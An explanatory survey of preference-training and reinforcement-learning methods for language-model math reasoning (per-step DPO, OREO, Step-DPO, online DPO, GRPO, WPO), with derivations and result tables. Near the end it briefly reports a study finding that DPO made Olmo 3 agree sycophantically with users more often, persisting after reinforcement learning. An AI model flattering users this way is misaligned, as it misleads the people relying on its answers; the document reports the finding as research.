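*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024) measures how much credit assignment matters. Setlur, Garg and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems like those in GSM8K and MATH, with solutions. They then trained DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B using several methods and different numbers of synthetic problems.

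Imitating the solutions reduced the error rate slowly, roughly in proportion to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of problems. At these rates, doubling the number of problems removes about 10% of the errors on GSM8K and 3% on MATH. Imitating the fine-tuned model's own correct solutions was as effective as doubling the number of problems. But adding more of these solutions to the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it eventually made results worse.

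Setlur and colleagues attribute the harm to bad steps in solutions that reach the right answer. One solution to the wallet problem includes the wrong step that Betty needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars, but never uses that figure and still arrives at 5. When they deliberately inserted such steps into correct solutions and trained a model on them, it did worse than the model that had written the solutions. Imitation thus has its own credit assignment problem, because it reinforces every step of a successful solution.

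Standard DPO, which paired a correct solution with a wrong one from the fine-tuned model, didn't solve this. Its performance stayed largely flat as the number of problems grew. Tuning beta limited the damage but didn't fully prevent it. Pairing the solutions that differed most in wording helped somewhat.

The version that worked, per-step DPO, follows the method of *Self-Explore* and cuts each wrong solution short. Setlur and colleagues took eight wrong solutions per problem. The model wrote several continuations after each step, and a program checked their final answers. The first step with the lowest success rate marks where the model could no longer recover. The rejected response ends at that step, while the chosen response is still a full correct solution.

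They counted a step as recoverable if at least one of five continuations succeeded. If a single continuation succeeds 20% of the time, at least one of five succeeds 67% of the time, and if it succeeds 50% of the time, at least one of five succeeds 97% of the time. Most steps therefore score close to 1, which makes the estimates less noisy, and the steps from which the model rarely recovers stand out. These aren't always the steps that contain the mistake. A model that has written "50 + 30 = 80" can still add the parents' $15, so the cut may come at step 4.

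Per-step DPO kept improving as the data grew, with both models and on both datasets. It performed about as well as imitation did with eight times as many synthetic problems. This gain is smaller than it may sound, because at the rates above, eight times the data removes about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. Per-step DPO also takes much more computation, since eight wrong solutions of five steps each need 200 continuations per problem.

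Setlur and colleagues then cut correct solutions in the same way and used the shortened versions as additional rejected responses. This teaches the model to avoid steps like "Betty needs 200", even when they lead to the right answer. Adding these responses lowered the error rate on MATH at every dataset size.

Standard and per-step DPO used the same loss and starting model, so the comparison is good evidence that cutting off the rejected response after the failure matters. But the correct steps before the failure remain in the rejected response, and their contribution to the loss cancels only if the chosen solution begins with the same text.

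The method also depends on sampled continuations to reveal where the model tends to go wrong. In a simpler task, finding a path through a star-shaped graph, per-step DPO helped models that had trained briefly but not one that had memorised its training data. That model's continuations succeeded on the training graphs, so they no longer showed which step was critical.

### Per-step DPO as reinforcement learning

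Setlur and colleagues explain the gain through a quantity called the advantage, which measures how much a step changes the chance of success. Suppose that after step 2 of the wallet problem, the model adds up all three amounts 60% of the time, and when it does, it succeeds 95% of the time. The other 40% of the time, it forgets the parents' gift and succeeds only 5% of the time. The chance of success before step 3 is 59%, so the correct version of step 3 has an advantage of 0.36 and the wrong one an advantage of −0.54. A step that leaves the chance unchanged has an advantage of 0.

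Advantage-weighted reinforcement learning imitates the model's own steps but gives each a weight that grows with its advantage. With $y_i$ as the $i$-th step and $A$ as its advantage, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\sum_i e^{A(y_i)/\beta}\,\log\pi(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})\right]$$

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each step by $e^{A/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. With $\beta = 0.5$, it writes the correct version of step 3 about 90% of the time, up from 60%.

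DPO has the same best policy if both responses in every pair share their first steps and differ only in the next one. The proof repeats the derivation of DPO, with the partial solution in place of the prompt, the next step in place of the response, and the advantage in place of the reward.

Setlur and colleagues' main experiments met these conditions only approximately. Their chosen responses were full solutions that didn't have to start the same way as the rejected ones. The theorem also requires the worse step to win some comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the better step wins 71% of the time when the advantage gap is 0.9. In the experiments' data, however, the correct solution always wins, so DPO has no finite target.

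*GPO* (2025) restates the theorem and focuses training on critical steps. Its version of DPO scored about 1 to 7 points higher than ordinary DPO on each of the seven reported tests.

### What DPO loses by adding up the steps

A derivation of DPO from a token-by-token equation shows what a whole-answer comparison leaves out. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, begin with the value $V_t$ of a partial solution. This is the reward that the best policy can expect from that point on, minus the KL penalty it will incur. At every token, the best policy satisfies the soft Bellman equation:

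$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}=r_t+V_{t+1}-V_t$$

The reward $r_t$ is zero until the last token, and the value after the last token is also zero. The best policy therefore raises the probability of tokens that increase the value and lowers the probability of tokens that reduce it.

Adding up the equation over a whole solution makes the intermediate values cancel:

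$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=R(y)-V_0$$

The left side is the solution's implicit reward. The starting value $V_0$ is the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ from the original derivation of DPO. It cancels here in the same way, and the DPO loss follows.

Suppose the rejected wallet solution has a value of 0.6 at the start and after steps 1 and 2, a value of 0.05 after step 3, and a final reward of 0. The token-by-token equation implies implicit rewards of 0, 0, −0.55 and −0.05 for the four steps. The summed equation requires only that they total −0.6, so −0.15 for every step fits equally well. Comparisons among many different solutions could still separate the steps, because the same steps recur in different combinations, but DPO gets less information from each example and therefore needs more examples.

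Wang and colleagues' method, Offline Reasoning Optimization (OREO), keeps the separate equations. It trains a second network to estimate the value of partial solutions and adjusts the policy to reduce the mismatch at each token. It needs only solutions marked right or wrong, not pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent on mathematics problems and success rates in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks.

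| Training | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K, DeepSeekMath-7B | MATH, DeepSeekMath-7B | ALFWorld, unfamiliar settings, MiniCPM-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5 | 47.5 | 82.9 | 46.8 | 67.2 |
| Then correct answers only | 74.9 | 50.3 | 83.6 | 47.2 | 68.7 |
| Then DPO | 74.4 | 49.2 | 82.4 | 47.2 | 69.4 |
| Then OREO | 77.3 | 52.5 | 85.9 | 49.2 | 79.1 |

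OREO beat DPO by 2 to 3.5 points in mathematics and by almost 10 points in ALFWorld. But in mathematics DPO's learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of OREO's, and Wang and colleagues report no learning-rate sweep for DPO. DPO gained almost nothing at that rate in Oh and colleagues' experiments.

A variant of OREO provides a cleaner test by applying the equation only once, to the whole solution, so that it treats all tokens alike, as DPO does. It did worse than the token-by-token version, even with the best of the three KL penalty strengths that Wang and colleagues tried. A version that treats each reasoning step as a unit did about as well as the token-by-token one, so dividing the solution into individual tokens isn't necessary.

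Wang and colleagues also looked at the wallet problem. After the incorrect step "50 + 30 = 80", the value network's estimate dropped from 0.816 to 0.385, while the drop implied by the policy's log probability ratios was much smaller. On a harder problem from MATH, the value network scored the correct next step higher, but the policy's ratios did not. Two examples are weak evidence, but Wang and colleagues suggest a plausible reason for the difference. The policy scores all possible next tokens from the same hidden vector, while the value network processes the new step before scoring it.

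### Smaller pairs

*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) treats a single step as the unit of preference. The prompt consists of the problem and the correct steps so far, the chosen response is a correct next step, and the rejected response is an incorrect one. In the wallet example, the pair would contain only the chosen step "50 + 15 + 30 = 95" and the rejected step "50 + 30 = 80". DPO doesn't lower the probability of steps 1 and 2, because they are part of the prompt.

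Training on about 10,000 such pairs for fewer than 500 steps raised accuracy on MATH by almost 3% for models with more than 70 billion parameters. Lai and colleagues also found that pairs generated by the model itself worked better than pairs written by people or GPT-4.

Xu, Mao and colleagues, in *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), criticize the method for relying on people or GPT-4 to find the first error and for ignoring every other step. *CPL* (2024) argues that looking only for the first error explores too few lines of reasoning. Automatic labels can replace these judges. In a version that *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses for comparison, a reward model labels each step according to whether sampled continuations reach the correct answer. Step-Controlled DPO, which *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes, avoids searching for errors by generating solutions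 that go wrong from a chosen step onwards.

Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 trained on pairs of even shorter responses. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, searched for pivotal tokens, which sharply change the chance of success. Their program estimates this chance before and after a stretch of text by sampling continuations. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the program splits the stretch and repeats the test on each part, down to single tokens. The text before a pivotal token becomes the prompt, with a token that raises the chance of success as the preferred response and one that lowers it as the rejected response.

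The search shows that chosen solutions can contain harmful choices too. In one example, GPT-4o solved a problem from MATH that it got right only 31% of the time. A lucky token made success likely, but a later token, to which GPT-4o had given a probability of only 12%, made it less likely again. If this solution were the chosen response, DPO would strongly raise the harmful token's probability, because unlikely tokens have larger gradients.

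Pivotal tokens often aren't mistakes. Abdin and colleagues describe an equation that a solver can simplify by cross-multiplying or by multiplying both sides by each denominator in turn. Both methods are valid, but Phi-4 was more likely to reach the correct answer after cross-multiplying. A judge looking for the first error would miss this difference.

Phi-4's first round of DPO used about 250,000 pairs, most of them single-token pairs, including 76,552 in mathematics. A second round used about 850,000 pairs of whole answers, so the finished model's scores don't show how much the single-token pairs contributed. Using single-token pairs also doesn't rule out likelihood displacement, which Razin and colleagues produced with one-token responses.

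### Right answers and better answers

A program that checks final answers marks each solution correct or incorrect, but DPO uses only which of two solutions is preferred. This may be enough for the tone of an email, where any improvement is welcome. In mathematics, training can make the correct solution less likely even as the gap between it and the incorrect one widens, an effect called likelihood displacement.

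In *Surgical Post-Training*, Lin and Han (2026) tested this by changing the loss but not the pairs. They collected wrong solutions from Qwen3-8B and had Gemini 2.5 Pro correct them with as few changes as possible. In one solution, the model had counted rectangles on a four-by-four grid of dots as if it had five rows and columns, which gave 100 instead of 36. They kept about 4,000 pairs in which at most 60% of the corrected text was new.

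Their loss gives each response its own target:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_c)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-\hat r(y_r)\big)$$

The first term falls as the chosen response becomes more likely, and the second falls as the rejected one becomes less likely, so a large drop in the rejected response's probability can't make up for a drop in the chosen one's. In the earlier example, where the chosen response had become half as likely and the rejected one $10^{20}$ times less likely, DPO's weight on both was 0.011. The separate targets give the chosen response a weight of 0.52 and the rejected one 0.01.

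The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and the score on the instruction-following test IFEval.

| Training | Mathematics | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 83.0 |
| Imitating the corrected solutions | 50.5 | 80.0 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 84.7 |
| Target for the chosen response only | 45.3 | 83.7 |
| Separate targets | 51.5 | 85.8 |
| Separate targets, moving threshold | 52.1 | 84.8 |

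DPO hardly changed the mathematics score, while training with separate targets on the same pairs raised it by almost 5 points. During DPO, the implicit reward of the rejected solutions fell sharply and that of the chosen ones stopped growing, which fits Lin and Han's explanation. They report tuning the baselines, but they list no learning rate for DPO, and each score comes from a single trained model. Imitation alone raised the score by 3.7 points, so much of the improvement from separate targets may come from making the corrected solutions more likely.

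The highest-scoring version's targets are not fully absolute, because its loss compares each solution's implicit reward with a moving threshold, the running average of the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected solutions. If the dataset held only one pair, that average would lie midway between the pair's two rewards, and the loss would again depend only on the margin between them. The version without the threshold is therefore the better test of absolute targets, and it scored almost as well.

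Minimal corrections also localise the contrast, and they worked better than solutions written from scratch. With 2,000 pairs, the loss with the moving threshold scored 49.0 on mathematics using corrected solutions and 44.1 using solutions that Gemini wrote from scratch. The corrected solutions were also closer to the model's own style, so this comparison doesn't isolate credit assignment. DPO's failure on the 4,000 corrected pairs shows that a localised contrast isn't always enough. The two solutions in a pair often share the same words after the correction, and such similarity is a known cause of displacement.

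Preferences between whole solutions can teach reasoning without step labels if the loss also directly raises the likelihood of the chosen solution. Singh, Su and Howard (2026), in *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A*, trained three models on pairs of correct and flawed reasoning about data tables. For two of the models, DPO's average accuracy over four benchmarks was lower than that of both supervised baselines. Contrastive Preference Optimization, which drops the reference model and adds a likelihood term for the chosen response, beat every baseline on all three models. With Qwen3-14B, it scored 41.3% and DPO scored 16.8%. Because the method makes both changes at once, it is hard to credit the likelihood term alone, but neither change gives the loss any information about individual steps.

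### Does reinforcement learning need step credit?

Models can learn to reason without step labels. Reinforcement learning usually gives a mathematical solution one reward for its final answer, so it lacks step labels just as preferences between whole answers do. Yet *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* describes structured reasoning that emerges from such rewards alone, and in Lin and Han's experiments GRPO reached 36.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 28.0% for their own method.

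Averaging over many solutions can replace them. A step that makes no difference to success appears equally often in correct and wrong solutions, so the pushes on it cancel. "50 + 30 = 80" appears mostly in wrong ones, so the net push on it is downward. Let $p$ be the model's chance of solving a problem. If the chosen and rejected solutions are random correct and wrong samples from the current model, then

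$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_c)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_r)\big]=\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}$$

This follows from the definition of $p$ as the total probability of all correct solutions. At the start of training, DPO gives every pair the same weight, so for each problem its average update, like REINFORCE's, points in the direction that raises $p$ fastest. So although comparing whole answers makes each pair a noisy signal of which steps matter, it doesn't bias DPO's average update at the start.

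The average is correct only while the samples come from the current model, because once the policy changes, stored solutions no longer reflect how often each step leads to success. In Setlur and colleagues' study, standard DPO didn't meet this condition even at the start, because stronger models had written the chosen solutions. The student's usual wording of a correct step was therefore probably more common among the rejected solutions. This can't fully explain the flat results, since per-step DPO also used solutions from stronger models and still improved.

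Reinforcement learning generates new samples during training and uses many more of them than preference training on a fixed dataset. Lin and Han's GRPO run generated eight solutions to each of about 4,000 problems in each of ten passes, about 320,000 in total, while their own method trained on about 4,000 pairs. Step-level pairs can get more out of a small, fixed dataset, but finding the critical step by sampling takes many continuations per problem, so much of the computation moves from training to preparing the data.

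## Does training on fresh answers bring DPO level with reinforcement learning?

Standard DPO uses a different loss from online reinforcement learning, and it trains on a fixed set of answers instead of fresh ones. Either difference could explain why it often does worse. Running DPO on fresh answers, known as online DPO, separates the two explanations because it changes only the data. In the most direct test of this kind, on mathematics, online DPO matched Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now the standard method for online reinforcement learning with language models.

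### Iterative and online DPO

Iterative and online DPO repeat the same loop. The current policy generates several answers to each prompt, and a program or reward model scores them. The developer pairs a better answer with a worse one, updates the policy with the DPO loss, and uses the updated policy to generate the next answers. Each round covers a large set of prompts in iterative DPO, but only a single update in fully online DPO.

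Pang and colleagues' iterative version of DPO made further gains on GSM8K after the first round. The later rounds added more training as well as fresh answers, so the fresh answers may not account for the whole improvement.

The developer can keep the original reference model throughout or, as *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* describes, replace it with the current policy at the start of each round. Replacing it resets every margin to 0 and every pair weight to 1/2, so DPO updates the policy at full strength again. It also lets the policy move further from the original model. If every round reached the best policy under the RLHF objective, ten rounds with beta at 1 would lead to the same policy as one round with beta at 0.1.

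Training too long on the first answers can do lasting harm. In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO 200 times on one small batch, then trained it normally on the remaining data, and its mathematics scores never recovered. Using 200 repetitions is extreme, but in an iterative scheme the damaged model would also write the answers for the next round.

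### Why fresh rejected responses help

Making a wrong answer less likely helps most if the model would otherwise give it often. Removing an answer the model gives 20% of the time frees 20% of the probability for better answers, but removing one it gives once in 100,000 attempts directly frees almost nothing, although the update may still affect similar answers. Rejected responses in a fixed dataset become less useful in this way as training makes them unlikely, and those from another model may have been unlikely from the start.

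Fresh samples can also reveal mistakes that training has introduced. DPO can widen the margin within a pair while moving most of the probability to wrong answers outside it. The dataset doesn't contain those answers, so nothing in the loss corrects this. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* proves that, in a simplified setting, a DPO step doesn't change the probability of any response missing from the data. Sampling new answers from the policy would produce these wrong ones, a checker would mark them wrong, and the next update would lower their probability.

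Checking whether answers are correct matters as much as sampling them from the current policy. Pan and colleagues showed that when the policy's own answers are used as rejected responses regardless of quality, the training updates from them nearly cancel out. A checker instead selects answers that are wrong and that the policy is likely to produce.

### Changing only the age of the answers

By 2024, several studies had suggested that old data contributed to DPO's weaknesses. Tajwar and colleagues argued for training on a model's own samples, even mediocre ones. Shusheng Xu and colleagues found that PPO outperformed DPO. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that online DPO tolerated slightly old samples better than the other RLHF methods they tried.

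Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied the age of the answers by changing how often the model that wrote them received the latest parameters. It never received them in the offline run, received them after every update in the online run, and fell in between in the "semi-online" runs. GRPO always used fresh answers. For each mathematics problem, a program checked the answers, and the researchers paired a random correct one with a random wrong one for DPO.

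The table gives accuracy in percent on three sets of mathematics problems. The last column gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge. Those win rates come from separate runs on chat prompts, in which a reward model ranked the answers.

| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC 2023 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 39.4 |
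| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 61.1 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | – | – | – | 58.5 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 59.1 |

Training on fresh answers (online DPO) more than doubled DPO's gain on NuminaMath, from 2.5 points offline to 5.7. The differences between online DPO and GRPO in mathematics are too small to rank them. Refreshing the answers every 100 updates worked about as well as refreshing them after every update.

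The chat gap is harder to interpret because those runs used only 1,000 prompts. Every 32 updates covered the whole set, so a full run of 1,500 updates went through it about 47 times. Offline DPO trained on the same answers each time, while online DPO trained on new ones. Repetition, as well as the age of the answers, may have hurt offline DPO's results, though Lanchantin and colleagues chose the best checkpoint from each run, which may have limited the effect.

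These results don't rule out the DPO loss as a cause of poor performance when the data is old. Lanchantin and colleagues didn't run GRPO on old answers, and they tested only one starting model. In Le Roux and colleagues' experiment, TOPR did much better than DPO although both used stored answers. The two studies are consistent if the DPO loss works poorly with old answers but well with fresh ones.

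Lanchantin and colleagues found that the likelihood term that helped Pang and colleagues on GSM8K did not improve semi-online or online training on mathematics, which supports this reading. They attribute this to the chosen responses not losing much probability in the first place. Using every possible pair of correct and wrong answers, instead of one random pair, also made little difference.

Online DPO training often diverged suddenly, and Lanchantin and colleagues made it more stable by raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients plus epsilon, so if both are tiny, even noise can produce a full-sized step. In mathematics, keeping the original reference model made answers more likely to become very short. Both online DPO and GRPO also considerably narrowed the model's distribution over next tokens.

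### How GRPO works

For each prompt, GRPO proceeds as follows:

1. The current policy writes a group of $G$ answers.
2. A program or reward model gives each answer $y_i$ a reward $R_i$.
3. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, which gives the answer's advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

4. An update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others.

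Suppose two of eight answers are correct, with a reward of 1, and the other six have a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

If GRPO makes several updates with the same answers, it multiplies each token's update by its probability ratio and clips the result, as PPO does. Clipping stops these updates from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved far enough. Many versions also include a KL penalty.

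*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* points out that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage when the reward depends only on the result, so it has the same credit assignment problem as DPO.

### Is GRPO a form of DPO?

*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO is in effect a form of DPO, and illustrates this with the smallest possible group, two answers. If only one is correct, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1 and −1. If both are correct or both are wrong, the advantages are 0 and the prompt has no effect, just as it would yield no DPO pair.

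Before the policy has moved, the GRPO update for a mixed pair is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\nabla\log\pi(y_c)}{|y_c|}-\frac{\nabla\log\pi(y_r)}{|y_r|}\right]$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The DPO update is $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ times the same difference without the division by length. When the reference model is a copy of the current policy, $\sigma(-m)$ is 1/2. For two answers of equal length, the updates therefore point in exactly the same direction.

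DPO and GRPO become less alike as soon as the policy changes. DPO uses the total probability changes across both answers to set a single weight, so its updates to the two answers shrink together. GRPO clips each token separately, so it can stop lowering the probability of some tokens in the wrong answer while still raising the probability of the correct one. This difference matters little if training uses each answer once, but more if it reuses old answers.

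*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) extends the argument to larger groups. If $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct and there is no clipping, the GRPO update, leaving out any adjustment for length, is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar g_c-\bar g_r\big)$$

where $\bar g_c$ is the average gradient of the correct answers' log probabilities and $\bar g_r$ is that of the wrong ones. This equals a weighted average over all pairs of correct and wrong answers. The paper concludes that GRPO and DPO are equivalent up to positive weights. But weights can decide whether training works, as the contrast between naive REINFORCE and TOPR on stored answers showed.

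Even with fresh answers, the weights affect which problems count most. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* identifies the fraction in the formula as the setting that controls how strongly each problem contributes. The fraction is largest when half the answers are correct and zero when all are correct or all are wrong. The table compares a problem the model solves half the time with one it solves 10% of the time. The figures follow from the formulas and leave out differences in the gradients.

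| Method | Weight of the 50% problem relative to the 10% problem |
|---|---|
| Online DPO, one pair per problem | 1 |
| GRPO with large groups | 1.7 |
| GRPO with two answers | 2.8 |

With two answers per problem, GRPO gives more weight to the problem the model solves half the time, because that problem yields one right and one wrong answer in 50% of cases, compared with 18% for the harder problem. Online DPO with one pair per problem gives both problems the same weight, provided that the model writes enough answers to find a right and a wrong one for each.

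In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues compared training on groups of 2 answers with training on groups of 16, but didn't train a model with DPO. Across three models and five mathematics benchmarks, models trained with groups of 2 achieved 98.1% of the average score of those trained with groups of 16, using an eighth of the answers and 21% of the training time. For example, training on MATH raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MATH-500 from 47.2% to 75.2% with groups of 2 and 75.9% with groups of 16. The gap was sometimes wider. After training on another dataset, the same model scored 64.8% on AMC 2023 with groups of 2 and 69.7% with groups of 16.

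Wu and colleagues explain the result through noise. The gradients of correct and wrong answers to a prompt tend to vary together, so subtracting one from the other can remove some of this variation. If their correlation is 0.8, the best-weighted subtraction removes 64% of the variance. The experiments show that GRPO doesn't need a precise estimate of the average reward. Lanchantin and colleagues provide better evidence that the two losses perform similarly, because they trained models with both.

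### Reweighting old pairs

Sampling new answers takes computation, and someone or something has to judge them. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), which Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, introduced, keeps the old pairs and gives more weight to those that the current policy might have written. It multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight for each response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WPO}}=w(y_c)\,w(y_r)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$$

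In the derivation, $w(y)$ is the response's probability under the current policy. A long response has a minuscule probability, so Zhou and colleagues use the geometric mean of its token probabilities instead. They also adjust each token's probability for how certain the model is at that point:

$$w(y)=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

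The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.1. If it is one of ten equally likely tokens, the sum is 0.1 and the ratio is 1, which indicates a typical choice. If one other token has a probability of 0.9, the sum is 0.82 and the ratio is about 0.12, which indicates an unusual choice.

Zhou and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback pairs that other models had written. Averaged over five runs, WPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 20.6% to 24.4% for a Mistral 7B model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Weighting pairs only by the rejected response worked about as well as using both weights, while weighting them only by the chosen response did worse, usually worse than plain DPO. So the benefit seems to come mostly from rejected responses that the model might actually give, which fits Pan and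 colleagues' finding that a small share of such responses helped.

Using some real samples had a larger effect than reweighting. Plain DPO reached 37.9% for Mistral and 44.2% for Llama with a dataset that combined each model's own answers with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo also judged these answers, so freshness isn't the only possible cause of the improvement. Zhou and colleagues compared training only on a model's own answers with training only on other models' answers. Llama did better with its own answers, but Mistral did slightly better with the others', possibly because its own were poor. Fresh answers may therefore help less when the starting model is weak.

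Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that WPO corrects for old data only if the model that generated the data gave every response the same probability. Importance sampling would also divide by the response's probability under that model, but WPO omits this division.

Suppose the current policy gives answers A and B equal probability, but the data model wrote A 60% of the time and B 10%. A then appears in the data six times as often as B. WPO gives both answers the same weight, so A still has six times B's influence. Dividing each answer's weight by its probability under the data model would remove the imbalance.

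Zhou and colleagues' derivation avoids this problem by treating the dataset as a list of distinct pairs, each counted once. But long answers rarely repeat word for word, so a data model that favours one kind of answer will write many slightly different versions of it, each counted separately. The geometric mean also makes the correction approximate. If a 300-token response becomes $10^{10}$ times less likely, its unadjusted weight falls by only about 7%.

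Likelihood displacement can also occur with WPO. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes that WPO changes how much each pair counts but keeps an objective based on the relative margin.

Ackermann and colleagues tested WPO on pairs that the starting model had written. The table shows how often each trained model's answer beat a reference answer. A large reward model labelled the training pairs and also judged the results.

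| Task and model | DPO | WPO | PPO or GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 47.0 | 62.9 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 77.1 | 80.5 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 64.5 | 47.3 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 71.5 | 64.9 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 10.9 | 21.3 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 64.5 | 66.1 |

WPO beat DPO in three of the six cases, by small margins. The pairs here were on-policy at the start, so WPO had less to correct than in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. Only the first row averages several runs.

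### Fresh answers with an ageing reward model

In the same table, the reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO did worse than offline DPO in three of the six cases, even though they trained on fresh answers. Their reward model was trained on the starting policy's answers, so its rewards became less accurate as the policy changed and produced answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. A program that checks mathematics answers doesn't become outdated in this way.

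Ackermann and colleagues therefore retrained the reward model during training, giving more weight to old pairs that resembled the current policy's answers. This raised Pythia 2.8B's win rate from 47.3% with PPO to 75.4%. Each retraining also moved the reference point of the KL penalty, which accounts for part of such gains. In a test on Pythia 1B, moving only the reference point raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%.

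Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, also report little difference between DPO and GRPO on chat. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the starting model, DPO scored 40.3% on AlpacaEval 2, while GRPO scored 39.9% with a small reward model and 41.9% with a larger one. Their method, which gives each answer separate scores for several aspects of quality, reached 56.5%. In this comparison, a better reward changed the score far more than the choice between DPO and ordinary GRPO did.

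### DPO in recent training recipes

Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 use DPO alongside reinforcement learning. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checks. The last stage improved results further at both model sizes tested. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the developers tried five learning rates for DPO and got the best results at 2 × 10⁻⁶, four times the rate that Le Roux and colleagues used.

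The next generation, *Olmo 3* (2025), keeps the same order. Its DPO data includes 125,000 pairs of strong and weak Qwen responses, following Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis, and another 125,000 pairs that a GPT model judged. These pairs are offline and mostly off-policy, so this stage doesn't depend on fresh answers. Imitating the chosen responses made the model worse, but DPO made it a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

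Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily reverse problems introduced by DPO. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after DPO, and that the rate stayed high after reinforcement learning. Training on the Qwen pairs alone raised the rate more than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone.

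Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026) applies online DPO to its reasoning models after reinforcement learning. This step improves how the models converse and follow instructions. The developers remove the model's reasoning before a reward model scores the fresh answers, so the preferences concern what the user sees.

Preference training can reduce reasoning ability if it comes last and its prompts and rewards cover only chat. Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with online DPO, then continued training it on chat prompts. Its score on MATH-500 fell from 58.7% to 33.3%, below the 47.4% it had before any of this training. Both stages used the same loss function, so the change in prompts and rewards is the more likely cause. Training on both kinds of prompt together gave 57.3% on MATH-500 and raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 32.0% to 65.6%.
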